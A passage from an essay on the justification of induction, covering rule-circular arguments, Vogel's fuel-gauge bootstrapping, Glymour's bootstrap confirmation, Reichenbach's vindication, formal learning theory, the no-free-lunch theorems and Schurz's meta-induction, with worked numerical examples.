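Probability theory does not remove the difficulty. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace published a rule for events that have happened *N* times and failed to happen *M* times. The probability that the event happens next time is

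(*N* + 1) / (*N* + *M* + 2).

A hypothesis generator with 20 hits and 80 misses would therefore have a 21 in 102 chance, or about 21%, of being right next time. But the derivation treats each hypothesis as an independent draw from the same bag of black and white balls. The logician John Venn called this a physical assumption. A generator that moves from Huntington's disease to depression is drawing from a different bag. Venn also found the rule hard to take seriously when there is little evidence. It implies that someone who has seen one shark, with a pilot fish beside it, should bet 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too.

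Some mathematical results about choosing between methods avoid assuming that the future resembles the past, but they guarantee less than Hume was asking for.

### Using a rule to defend the same rule

In 1958 the philosopher Max Black defended the argument that induction will probably succeed in the next case because it has succeeded in most of the varied cases examined so far. Many people find this argument hopeless.

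The argument is circular, but Richard Braithwaite had distinguished two kinds of circularity in 1953. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is one of its premises, as when someone argues that a witness is honest because the witness is honest. Such an argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion. An argument is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Black's argument is rule-circular. It is not premise-circular, because its premise concerns only past inductions and its conclusion concerns a future one.

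One defence of rule-circular arguments is that logic relies on them too. *Modus ponens* is the rule that lets us infer "the grass is wet" from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "it rained". Any argument that this rule is sound will use it somewhere, yet few people conclude that they should give it up.

James Van Cleve and Stathis Psillos held that a reliable rule can justify a belief even if the person using it has not first shown that it is reliable. If induction is reliable, someone who uses it to conclude that it is reliable has a justified belief. Psillos applied this idea to inference to the best explanation. He argued that the best explanation of why scientists' methods work so well is that the theories behind those methods are roughly true. Scientists reached those theories by inferring the best explanation, so he concluded that this way of reasoning must be reliable.

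The defence is of limited use because it is conditional. Someone who wonders whether induction is reliable learns only that, if it is, Black's argument justifies believing so. *Braithwaite's Inductive Justification of Induction* (1961) judged Braithwaite's attempt the most carefully constructed of its kind but argued that the whole approach was misguided.

The standard objection is that people could defend a terrible rule in the same way. A *counter-inductivist* expects patterns to reverse, so after a month of rain they predict a dry day. Most of their predictions have failed, but by counter-induction that is a reason to expect the next one to succeed.

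The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people have to start from the ways of reasoning they already have, and may use them until they find a specific reason for doubt. There is plenty of reason to doubt counter-induction, because it keeps giving false conclusions. Frank Ramsey noted in 1926 that memory is in a similar position to induction. Psychologists can test how accurate memory is, but they have to remember the results.

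Counting counter-induction's failures against it is an inductive argument, so it will not persuade a counter-inductivist. It also fails to separate rules that have the same record. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before the end of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be grue has therefore been right as often as someone who expects them to be green, but the two disagree about emeralds dug up in 2031.

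Goodman's answer was to prefer words, such as "green", that people have often used in successful generalisations. Paul Teller objected that scientists could then never confirm anything new. A concept such as conductance has no record of successful use when first proposed, so Goodman's rule would count against the very hypotheses that critics of a logic of discovery thought hardest to produce.

### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

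Epistemologists use "bootstrapping" for a kind of self-check that Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the case. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. Each day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

She reasons the same way on other days, when the gauge gives different readings. After many days, she notes that the gauge has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

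Vogel aimed the case at *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which is close to what Van Cleve needs for his defence of induction. On this view, Roxanne's belief that the tank is full is justified because the gauge is reliable. She can also see that the gauge reads full, and if the tank is full and the gauge reads full, the gauge is right today. She has plainly learned nothing about the gauge, but it is hard to find the faulty step.

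Rejecting the final generalisation does not help much. In Titelbaum's version of the story, Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can deduce from a single reading that it is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that blocking any of the later steps has drawbacks. If Roxanne may believe that the gauge has made no mistakes in ten days, it is odd to tell her not to believe that it is reliable.

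Titelbaum locates the trouble in the whole procedure, which he calls a *no-lose investigation*. An investigation of a claim is of this kind if three things are true:

- The person does not yet have justification for the claim.
- The person knows in advance that the investigation will not provide justification for rejecting it.
- The person knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will provide justification for believing it.

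His other example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has had any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king hears a long evening of stories, which happen to be true. He should be no more confident in the rumour than before, because he arranged to hear such stories either way.

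Vogel had doubted this diagnosis because the process by which people know that they are conscious seems perfectly good, even though it can't give any other answer. Titelbaum replies that anyone who starts that investigation already has justification for its conclusion, so the investigation doesn't meet his first condition.

Titelbaum limits his principle to cases where people keep the relevant information they started with, because forgetting could make a claim justified from someone's point of view without any new evidence. This could happen if they had evidence for the claim but forgot a good reason to discount it.

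### Testing one part of a theory with another

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour used the word "bootstrapping" for a respectable practice in which scientists use a theory to work out what their measurements imply, then use the results to test a hypothesis from the same theory.

A simple example is the gas law, *PV* = *kT*, where *P* is the pressure of a fixed amount of gas, *V* its volume, *T* its temperature and *k* a constant that nobody measures directly.

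1. A chemist measures *P* = 2, *V* = 3 and *T* = 300 in suitable units. If the law holds, *k* is 2 × 3 / 300, or 0.02.
2. The chemist changes the pressure to 4 and the temperature to 400. With the same *k*, the law gives *V* = 0.02 × 400 / 4, or 2.
3. The chemist measures the volume.

The first set of measurements could not have counted against the law, because any three numbers would have fitted it for some value of *k*. The third step could count against it, because a volume of 2.5 would mean that *k* had become 0.025, and that either the law was wrong or something else had changed.

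Van Fraassen, in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, agrees that this is a test, but not that the law helped to test itself. The chemist tested the claim that *PV*/*T* stays the same over time, which the calculation did not assume. Douven and Meijs, in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, report that Glymour later gave up the idea, known as "macho-bootstrapping", that a hypothesis can help to confirm itself.

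Glymour's better examples use one hypothesis to test another. Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, discusses the claim that planets farther from the centre of motion take longer to go round it. In Copernicus's theory, astronomers can work out the order of the planets without relying on this claim. Seen from the earth, Venus gets up to about 47 degrees from the sun and Mercury only about 28, so Venus must have the larger orbit. The claim then implies that Venus takes longer than Mercury to go round the sun.

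Astronomers can check this with the time *S* between two moments when the planet, the earth and the sun line up in the same order. For a planet inside the earth's orbit, the period *P* in days is given by

1/*P* = 1/365.25 + 1/*S*.

The synodic period *S* is about 584 days for Venus and 116 for Mercury, which gives orbital periods of about 225 and 88 days. If the observations had given Mercury the longer orbital period, they would have counted against the claim.

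Astronomers who followed Ptolemy had no such way to find the order of the planets. They ordered them by assuming that the slower ones were farther away. Anyone who then claimed to have discovered that farther planets are slower would have been in Roxanne's position. That claim was therefore testable within the other theory but not within Ptolemy's.

Two hypotheses can also depend on each other. According to Glymour, seventeenth-century astronomers could confirm Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses, only by using his second law, about how their speed changes, and could confirm the second only by using the first. Van Fraassen gives a small artificial case. Suppose a theory links three measurable quantities, *A*, *B* and *C*, to three hidden ones:

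- *A* = *x* + *u*
- *B* = *u* − *z*
- *C* = *x* + *z*

No single equation makes a prediction, since the hidden quantities can always take values that satisfy it. Together, the equations imply that *A* − *B* = *C*. Measurements of 3, 4 and −1 for *A*, *B* and *C* agree with this, while 3, 4 and 1 would refute it. So a theory can become testable when someone adds to it, and a larger theory can be better tested than a part of it. But the agreement does not show what the hidden quantities are, since values of 10, −7 and −11 for *x*, *u* and *z* fit the successful measurements, and so do 0, 3 and −1.

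### What a check that could have failed is worth

Roxanne's procedure and Glymour's tests both suggest that a self-check counts only if it could have counted against what it checks. Glymour made this a condition of his account. *Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp, 2013) uses an older debate in the philosophy of science to argue that modest restrictions on Roxanne's kind of reasoning are enough to save reliabilism from Vogel's case.

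Rosenkrantz puts Glymour's condition in terms of probability. A result, like the source of a hypothesis, is evidence only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Roxanne will record a match every day whether or not the gauge works, so her record is no evidence that it works. Suppose she instead checks the gauge, which has four marks, against a dipstick. A broken gauge that pointed at random would agree with the dipstick a quarter of the time, so ten agreements in a row would multiply the odds that the gauge is working rather than random by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

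This version also shows that "could have failed" is too weak a requirement. Barnett imagines an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor, Raymond, asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes. A fool might have said no, so the check could have failed. But every knave would also say yes. If the three types are equally common, the probability that the stranger is a knight rises only from 33% to 40%, because a yes rules out only half the fools. Raymond would learn much more by asking ten questions whose answers he already knows.

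*Response to Howson and Laudan* (Mayo, 1997) holds that passing a test supports a hypothesis only if the test would very probably have exposed any error in it. Mayo's example is a college-entrance test that every well-prepared student passes, along with 5% of the unprepared. Mary passes, but she comes from a group in which 999 students in 1,000 are unprepared. Her pass cuts the odds that she is unprepared from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1, which is still a probability of 98%. Mayo objects to concluding that Mary is unprepared, since the conclusion would have been the same whatever her result. A defender of the calculation can answer that the 98% comes from what is known about the group and that the test counted in Mary's favour. On either view, a test gives no reason to accept a conclusion that would have been the same whatever the result.

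Even a demanding test can miss an error that affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose the chemist's thermometer always reads 10% too high, so the two temperatures appear to be 330 and 440. The chemist calculates *k* as 6/330 and predicts a volume of (6/330) × 440 / 4, which is still 2. The measured volume matches this prediction, so the test does not reveal the thermometer's error.

Glymour's account also has technical difficulties. An invented quantity can connect a hypothesis to unrelated evidence, so someone could seem to confirm a claim about swans by looking at shoes. Glymour revised his account to prevent this, but Christensen (1990) argues in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping* that the revision fails completely and that similar revisions would too.

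The criterion does not settle the dispute over induction either, because the counter-inductivist can meet it. What each person concludes about their own rule depends on how it has done so far:

| Record of the rule so far | An inductivist using induction expects | A counter-inductivist using counter-induction expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | it will work next time | it will fail next time |
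| Mostly wrong | it will fail next time | it will work next time |

Either rule could have failed its own check. For example, a long run of successes would have forced the counter-inductivist to give up counter-induction. Almost everyone will find the inductivist more sensible, because induction has been right in the past and counter-induction has been wrong. But treating past success as a reason for trust is itself inductive reasoning.

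So the criterion excludes the worst self-checks but does not end the regress. Roxanne's dipstick tests the gauge only if she can trust the dipstick and her eyesight. In Stewart Cohen's description of the problem, it seems that people can't trust their senses without some reason to think them reliable, but also that they can't get such a reason without using their senses. If both are true, they can never start trusting their senses.

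Philosophers disagree about which to give up. Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out Roxanne's reasoning leads to scepticism. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to rely on basic sources such as perception without evidence, but not on a fuel gauge. Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake came on the first morning, when she trusted an unchecked gauge to tell how much fuel she had. If he is right, self-checks pose no special problem, but we again need evidence that a source is reliable before we rely on it.

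Researchers checking a method can usually stop well before they have to justify relying on perception. To test whether a program proposes good drugs, for example, they can use cell cultures and statistical methods that other people have tested for other reasons. The result is open to doubt if those are faulty, but it does not depend on trusting the program.

### Rules of method as claims about means and ends

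In *Progress or Rationality?* (1987), Laudan set out *normative naturalism*, the view that rules of method are advice about how to reach a goal, and that facts determine whether the advice is sound. On this view, "prefer theories that make surprising predictions" is short for "if you want theories that will keep predicting well, prefer those that have made surprising predictions". This is true only if theories chosen in that way predict better than theories chosen in other ways, which people can investigate.

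The rule that drug trials should be blinded, for example, began as a discovery. Researchers found that patients often improve because they expect to, and that doctors' hopes affect what they report. They therefore began to conceal who was getting the real treatment, first from patients and later from doctors. Nobody could have worked out by logic alone that drug trials need this precaution.

Laudan knew he needed a rule to start from. He proposed that if one method has regularly served an aim in the past and its rivals have not, people should expect it to serve that aim better in future. He thought nearly everyone who argues about scientific method already accepts this rule, so they could use it to settle their other disagreements. The rule is a form of induction, and Laudan did not offer it as an answer to Hume.

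In the 1980s Laudan and the historians Arthur Donovan and Rachel Laudan organised a project to test theories of scientific change against history. They collected claims from Kuhn, Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend, Laudan himself and others, and restated them in a common vocabulary free of each author's special terms. Historians and philosophers then compared selected claims with episodes such as Galileo's defence of Copernicus, Kekulé's theory of benzene and the acceptance of plate tectonics. Several of the resulting studies, published in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), found that successful new predictions had mattered less to scientists than Lakatos's theory implied.

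This was more systematic than picking whichever episode suits an argument, but it fell well short of what Laudan's naturalism requires. Many of the claims described how scientists behave, but to learn whether a rule serves a goal, researchers would also have to compare how science went when people followed the rule and when they didn't. If theories chosen by one rule lasted 70% of the time and those chosen by another lasted 50%, researchers would need about 90 episodes of each kind to detect the difference, according to the formula used earlier for comparing hit rates. The project had fewer than 20 episodes in all.

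Van Fraassen had already raised a similar worry about historical arguments for standards of evidence. He argues that finding several cases in which a later theory was better and also did better by some standard establishes "little or nothing" about the standard. He compares such arguments to concluding that vitamin C has healing powers because some patients took it and recovered.

The philosopher Harvey Siegel made a deeper objection in 1990. To accept that a rule serves a goal, people need good evidence that it does, and they need a standard for what counts as good evidence. If that standard is also just a means to some goal, they need evidence that it works, which requires another standard, and so on. Siegel concluded that some standards of good reasoning can't be merely useful means. He also objected that Laudan's view gives too little guidance on which goals to have. For example, someone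 who wants comforting beliefs can have excellent evidence that avoiding people who disagree with them serves that goal.

Laudan answered that a reason can be good only relative to some aim, and that people can criticise aims too. An aim may be impossible to achieve, as certainty about the laws of nature seems to be, or may conflict with what someone actually does. That is a fair reply about certainty, but it gives no reason to object to someone who wants comfort, gets it and is consistent about it. Siegel is right about evidence, since historical records can't show which standard to use in reading them. But his own view leaves the same gap. He would have to explain how people know which standards are right, and if they know it by reasoning well, they are already relying on those standards.

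### Examining reasoning with the reasoning one has

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts that people can't get outside their own reasoning. He considers someone who keeps asking why until they reach induction, or the preference for simple explanations. He thinks the person should keep examining these principles rather than declare that they need no justification, and should do so using everything they currently believe, including the principles themselves. The alternatives are to use reasoning they trust less or to use none.

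Someone who wonders whether to trust their brain can consider how natural selection produced it, where psychologists have found that it goes wrong, and how well it does compared with other ways of solving problems. All of this uses the brain, but Yudkowsky thinks it differs from ordinary circular argument because no belief is exempt from examination and the person may end up changing some of them. Kahneman did something similar when he used memory, arithmetic and the training school's reports to check his own assessments of officer candidates.

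Yudkowsky grants that a mind could be consistently counter-inductive and approve of itself on reflection. He thinks no argument would change such a mind, just as none would persuade a rock, but he does not consider this a reason for anyone else to reason as it does. In his view, the purpose of examining one's reasoning is to get more things right, which does not require persuading every possible mind.

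This advice is hard to fault, because nobody has anything else to reason with. It also fits how Titelbaum's criterion works in practice, since a person who reflects honestly can get an unwelcome answer. But it does not prove that the reasoning is sound, and a consistent counter-inductivist could follow the same advice. Reflection can also be slow. Einstein had to find the mistake in his argument for the *Entwurf* equations with the same abilities that had produced it, which took him about a year.

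## What can be proved about choosing methods by their record

Because answers to Hume tend to be circular, some philosophers and mathematicians have tried to prove a weaker claim, that a way of predicting will do about as well as any alternative, whatever the world is like.

### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach made the best-known early attempt in the 1930s. He thought of prediction as estimating how often something happens in the long run. The straight rule uses the proportion observed so far as the estimate, so if a coin lands heads in 53 of its first 100 tosses, the estimate is 53%. If the proportion of heads approaches a fixed value as the tosses continue, that value is the *limiting frequency*, and the straight rule's estimates approach it too. If the proportion never settles, there is no limiting frequency for any method to find. The straight rule will therefore find the limiting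 frequency if any method can.

The argument is valid, but infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. One adds 10/*n* to the observed proportion after *n* tosses. It gives 63% rather than 53% after the first 100 tosses, but after a million it differs from the straight rule by only 0.001 percentage points. Another gives 90% for the first billion tosses and follows the straight rule from then on. Whatever estimate someone wants to make today, some rule with Reichenbach's guarantee gives it, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer 53% to 90%.

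Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers another objection more damaging, which is that a method can predict well even when there is no limiting frequency. Suppose a sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of heads swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every toss. So could a clairvoyant, if there were one. Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's successes and expect them to continue, but he never worked out how to apply the straight rule to both the tosses and the clairvoyant's record at the same time.

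### Settling on the right answer without knowing it

Reichenbach's idea of eventual success also applies to questions that aren't about frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a field that grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. A learner solves a question *in the limit* if, whatever the true answer is, the learner gives that answer after some finite number of observations and never changes it. The learner doesn't have to know when this has happened.

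Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether all the ravens she will ever see are black. She says yes until she sees one that isn't, and no from then on. If they are all black, she is right from the start, and if the 500th is white, she is right from the 500th. A sceptic who refuses to say yes without proof will never give the right answer if all the ravens are black. This is an argument for taking an inductive risk that doesn't assume ravens are alike.

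In a harder case, the ornithologist will see endlessly many swans and knows that either only finitely many are black or only finitely many are white. She has to work out which. No finite number of observations can refute either possibility, because the swans she has seen of either colour might be the exceptions. But she can always guess that the colour she has seen less often is the exception. The exceptions must run out at some point, so the other colour will eventually take the lead and keep it, and her guess will be right from then on.

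Now suppose there might be endlessly many swans of both colours. No method can then settle in the limit whether only finitely many are black. Imagine that the ornithologist sees only white swans until she answers "finitely many", and then sees one black swan. The same pattern then repeats each time she gives that answer. If she ever stops giving it, she sees only finitely many black swans, so the answer was right. If she keeps giving it, she sees endlessly many, so it was wrong.

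Kevin Kelly, who also proved that a suitable test can be turned into a generator, gives a general theorem in a 1996 book. A question is solvable in the limit exactly when each possible answer can be split into a finite or infinite list of narrower claims, each of which observations would eventually refute if it were false. For example, "finitely many swans are black" splits into "at most one", "at most two" and so on, but "infinitely many swans are black" has no such list unless background knowledge narrows the possibilities. Whether the question is solvable can therefore depend on which hypotheses the inquirer starts with.

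That dependence is clear in a simple method that Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, calls learning by enumeration. The learner lists the hypotheses in some order and always uses the first one that fits the data. Each hypothesis here predicts a complete sequence of observations, so every false one fails sooner or later. If the true hypothesis is on the list, only finitely many come before it, so the learner must eventually reach it. If it isn't, the learner can go through the list forever.

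Putnam showed in 1963 that a computer can't get round this by considering every pattern that a program can produce. For any program that predicts the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each item is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is wrong every time, but a second program could predict the sequence perfectly by running the first one and reversing its answers. Jantzen argued that scientists' heuristics must lead back to a general procedure that doesn't depend on the subject. No procedure can work on every pattern that a program could produce, but Putnam's result doesn't rule out one that works on the patterns scientists actually meet.

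A method that succeeds in the limit can also give nonsensical answers in the short run, which was a problem for Reichenbach too. Learning theorists respond by adding the goal of changing one's mind as few times as possible. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they are green up to some day and blue afterwards. Someone who says "all green" until a blue one turns up will change their mind at most once. Someone who expects the change on day 3 may have to switch to "all green" when it doesn't happen, and switch again when a blue emerald appears on day 50.

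This gives a reason to prefer green to grue that doesn't depend on which word is more familiar. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same goal favours grue with other sets of possibilities.

The philosopher and computer scientist Oliver Schulte applied these ideas to particle physics. His method looks for conservation laws that allow every reaction physicists have observed and rule out as many of the others as possible. Given the known data, it finds laws that make exactly the same predictions as the ones physicists use, such as conservation of charge and baryon number. When Schulte also let the method propose unseen particles, it proposed the electron antineutrino, which carries off the missing energy in beta decay. This is better than a rule of simply proposing an unseen carrier, because the method also determines when to propose one. But Schulte had already decided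 that the answer would be a set of conservation laws.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no way of learning from data is better than any other. Suppose a chemist is studying reactions that vary in temperature (high or low), acidity (high or low) and which of two amines they use. The chemist has tried six of the eight combinations and wants to predict whether the other two, X and Y, will produce crystals. The table shows how many mistakes two predictions would contain in each possible case.

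| Which reactions really produce crystals | Mistakes if the chemist predicts both | Mistakes if the chemist predicts only X |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Only X | 1 | 0 |
| Only Y | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

Each column contains four mistakes in eight predictions. The same is true of predicting only Y and of predicting neither, so the chemist's reasons for choosing a prediction make no difference to the average. In general, if we average over all the ways the unseen cases could turn out, every learner is wrong half the time. Someone who extrapolates from the six known results does no better than someone who predicts the opposite.

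Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object to the averaging. Giving the four cases equal weight, whatever the first six reactions did, assumes that those six give no information about the other two. Nobody can learn anything in a world like that, so all learners do equally well in it. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers unequal weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert also has to justify equal weights, or any other assignment of probabilities to possible worlds.

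They do accept a weaker result that needs no weights. Any fixed rule that goes from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Putnam's reversed sequence is an example. But they point out that many standard methods also require the user to supply a *model*, the set of hypotheses to choose from, so these methods are not fixed rules of this kind. Such methods can be justified relative to the model.

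The simplest method picks the hypothesis in the model that made the fewest mistakes on the data. Suppose the model contains *K* hypotheses and the data are *n* cases drawn independently from the same source as future cases. On average, the chosen hypothesis's error rate will exceed that of the best hypothesis in the model by at most √(ln(*K*)/(2*n*)). For 1,000 hypotheses and 500 cases, this is about 0.083, so if the best hypothesis is wrong 10% of the time, the chosen one will be wrong at most about 18% of the time on average. Picking the hypothesis with the *most* mistakes would tend to find the worst one, so the ordinary method is better than its opposite.

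A method can meet this guarantee and still be nearly useless if the model is poor, for example if the best hypothesis in it is wrong 45% of the time. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that no model has an absolute justification, because every model fails in some situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and add that trying to justify the choice of model leads back to Hume's problem.

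### Following the best forecasters

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends *meta-induction*, or induction about methods, which relies on the methods that have predicted best so far. It doesn't even assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Schurz distinguishes it from *object-induction*, which is induction about events, such as expecting the next raven to be black. His case for meta-induction is based on theorems from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

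The theorems concern a game played in rounds. In each round, several forecasters predict an event, for example by giving a probability of rain. The learner sees their forecasts and then makes a forecast too. After the outcome is known, the learner and each forecaster receive a loss between 0, for a perfect forecast, and 1. The events can follow any pattern or none, and an opponent could even choose them to make the learner do badly.

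Copying whoever has the best record is risky in this game. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain, another always predicts no rain, and the weather is always the opposite of the forecast the learner copies. The learner is wrong every day, although one of the forecasters must be right at least half the time.

A safer method is to average the forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. A common choice of weight is *e*^(−*ηL*), where *L* is the forecaster's total loss so far and *η* controls how sharply losses reduce the weight. For 10 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, a good value of *η* is about 0.136. A forecaster with a total loss of 20 then gets about 15 times the weight of one with a total loss of 40.

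For *m* forecasters and *T* rounds, the learner's average loss will exceed the best forecaster's by at most

√(ln(*m*)/(2*T*)).

For 10 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this bound is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034. If the best forecaster has an average loss of 0.2, the learner's will be no more than 0.234, whatever the weather. The result assumes that the learner knows the number of rounds in advance and that the loss from an average of forecasts is never greater than the average of the individual forecasts' losses. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) gives a version that holds after any number of rounds, but its bound is larger, about 0.085 in this example.

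This can be proved without knowing anything about the weather. The reason is easiest to see with a different score, in which a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened loses −ln *p*. A forecaster's total loss is then −ln of the probability they gave to the whole sequence of weather. Suppose the learner starts by trusting ten forecasters equally and updates by the usual rules of probability. The learner's probability for the whole sequence is the average of the forecasters' ten probabilities, so it is at least a tenth of the highest. The learner's total loss can therefore exceed the best forecaster's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long the game lasts.

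Meta-induction deals with Reichenbach's clairvoyant, because a learner who can see the clairvoyant's forecasts will soon give them nearly all the weight. It is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the weather is like a series of fair coin tosses, the learner will still keep up with the best forecaster in the long run, but every forecaster will do about as badly as a guesser.

### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

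Schurz uses this result to justify ordinary induction. Methods that extrapolate observed patterns have predicted better so far than astrology or divination, so a meta-inductivist should favour them now. Unlike Max Black's argument, this one isn't rule-circular, because Schurz relies on a theorem to justify trusting a method now on the basis of its good record.

Sterkenburg thinks this argument achieves a lot but justifies less than it seems to. It supports following science's predictions only for now, because another method could overtake science later. It also requires science to be far ahead of its rivals. If science has 30% of the weight and its rivals together have 70% and predict the opposite, the learner's forecast will be closer to theirs. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) tries to extend the argument from the next prediction to general claims.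 *Crossing Levels* (Henderson 2023) questions the whole step from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi asks which methods count as ordinary induction. Extrapolation works well for sunrises and badly for share prices, so induction's record depends on what we count as induction. Bakshi also revives Goodman's problem. A pool could contain ordinary induction and nine methods that have agreed with it until now but will predict the opposite tomorrow. All ten would have the same record and therefore the same weight, so the learner would put 90% of the total weight on the opposite of what induction predicts.

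The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji suggested including methods that switch on every possible future date. Only one of them switches tomorrow, so nearly all the weight would support induction. Schurz objects that methods may switch more than once, and that if we include all of those, their predictions for tomorrow divide evenly.

He replies first that his claim about induction's record concerns methods people have actually used, and nobody has used these. Second, a learner can do nearly as well in the long run as any method that switches between ordinary ones, without tracking each such method separately, provided the switches become rare enough. The long-run guarantee therefore still holds, but the records alone still give no reason to predict green rather than grue for tomorrow's emerald. Leaving the odd methods out of the pool settles the choice, and someone decides to do that before looking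 at any record.

The pool also changes, because people keep thinking of new methods. Sterkenburg (2019) argues in a follow-up paper that Schurz needs a guarantee that covers this. In reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the theorem to pools whose size grows less than exponentially over time. Some such limit seems necessary, because if the number of forecasters doubled every round, ln(*m*)/*T* in the formula would stay at about 0.69 instead of shrinking, and the bound would stay at about 0.59.

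### Choosing between hypothesis generators

A laboratory could apply the same idea to hypothesis generators. In each round it would test one hypothesis from one of its ten generators, counting a hit as a loss of 0 and a miss as a loss of 1. It would gradually favour the generators with the best records. This is harder than following weather forecasters, because the laboratory sees only the result for the generator it chose. Schurz notes that similar theorems cover this case, called a *multi-armed bandit* problem.

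Their guarantees are weaker. A standard bound on the average excess loss is √(2*m* ln(*m*)/*T*), which is about 0.21 for 10 generators and 1,000 tests. If the best generator has a hit rate of 20%, this bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 18,400 tests.

The earlier estimate, that about 200 hypotheses from each generator can be enough to tell two generators apart, assumed that hit rates stay constant. The bandit theorem allows for generators whose hit rates change in the worst possible way. A real laboratory would probably do much better than this worst case, but that claim depends on an assumption about how generators behave.

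A theory's success may also leave it unclear which method was responsible for it. In *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, Hetzroni compares this to Goodman's problem. Physicists often draw on successful theories for lessons about how to build new ones, but they need some way to decide which lessons will carry over. After astronomers found Neptune, for instance, Le Verrier could have concluded that unseen planets cause the unexplained motions of planets in general, or only those of distant planets. Both conclusions fitted Uranus equally well, but only the first implied that an unseen planet caused Mercury's unexplained motion.

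The most important limit for the bootstrapping problem is that meta-induction only chooses among methods already available. Schurz says that it can't succeed without competent methods to choose from, and he recommends continuing to try to improve the pool. Averaging can produce a forecast that nobody made, but never one outside the range of the forecasts being averaged. If every forecaster puts the chance of rain between 10% and 30%, so will the learner, even if it rains every day.

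Similarly, an astronomer in the 1890s could have shifted weight from Vulcan to Hall's altered law of gravity, but no reweighting could have added general relativity to the pool. A pool can include a program like BACON, and meta-induction might show that the program is worth relying on, but the hypotheses would still come from BACON, which someone would first have had to write.
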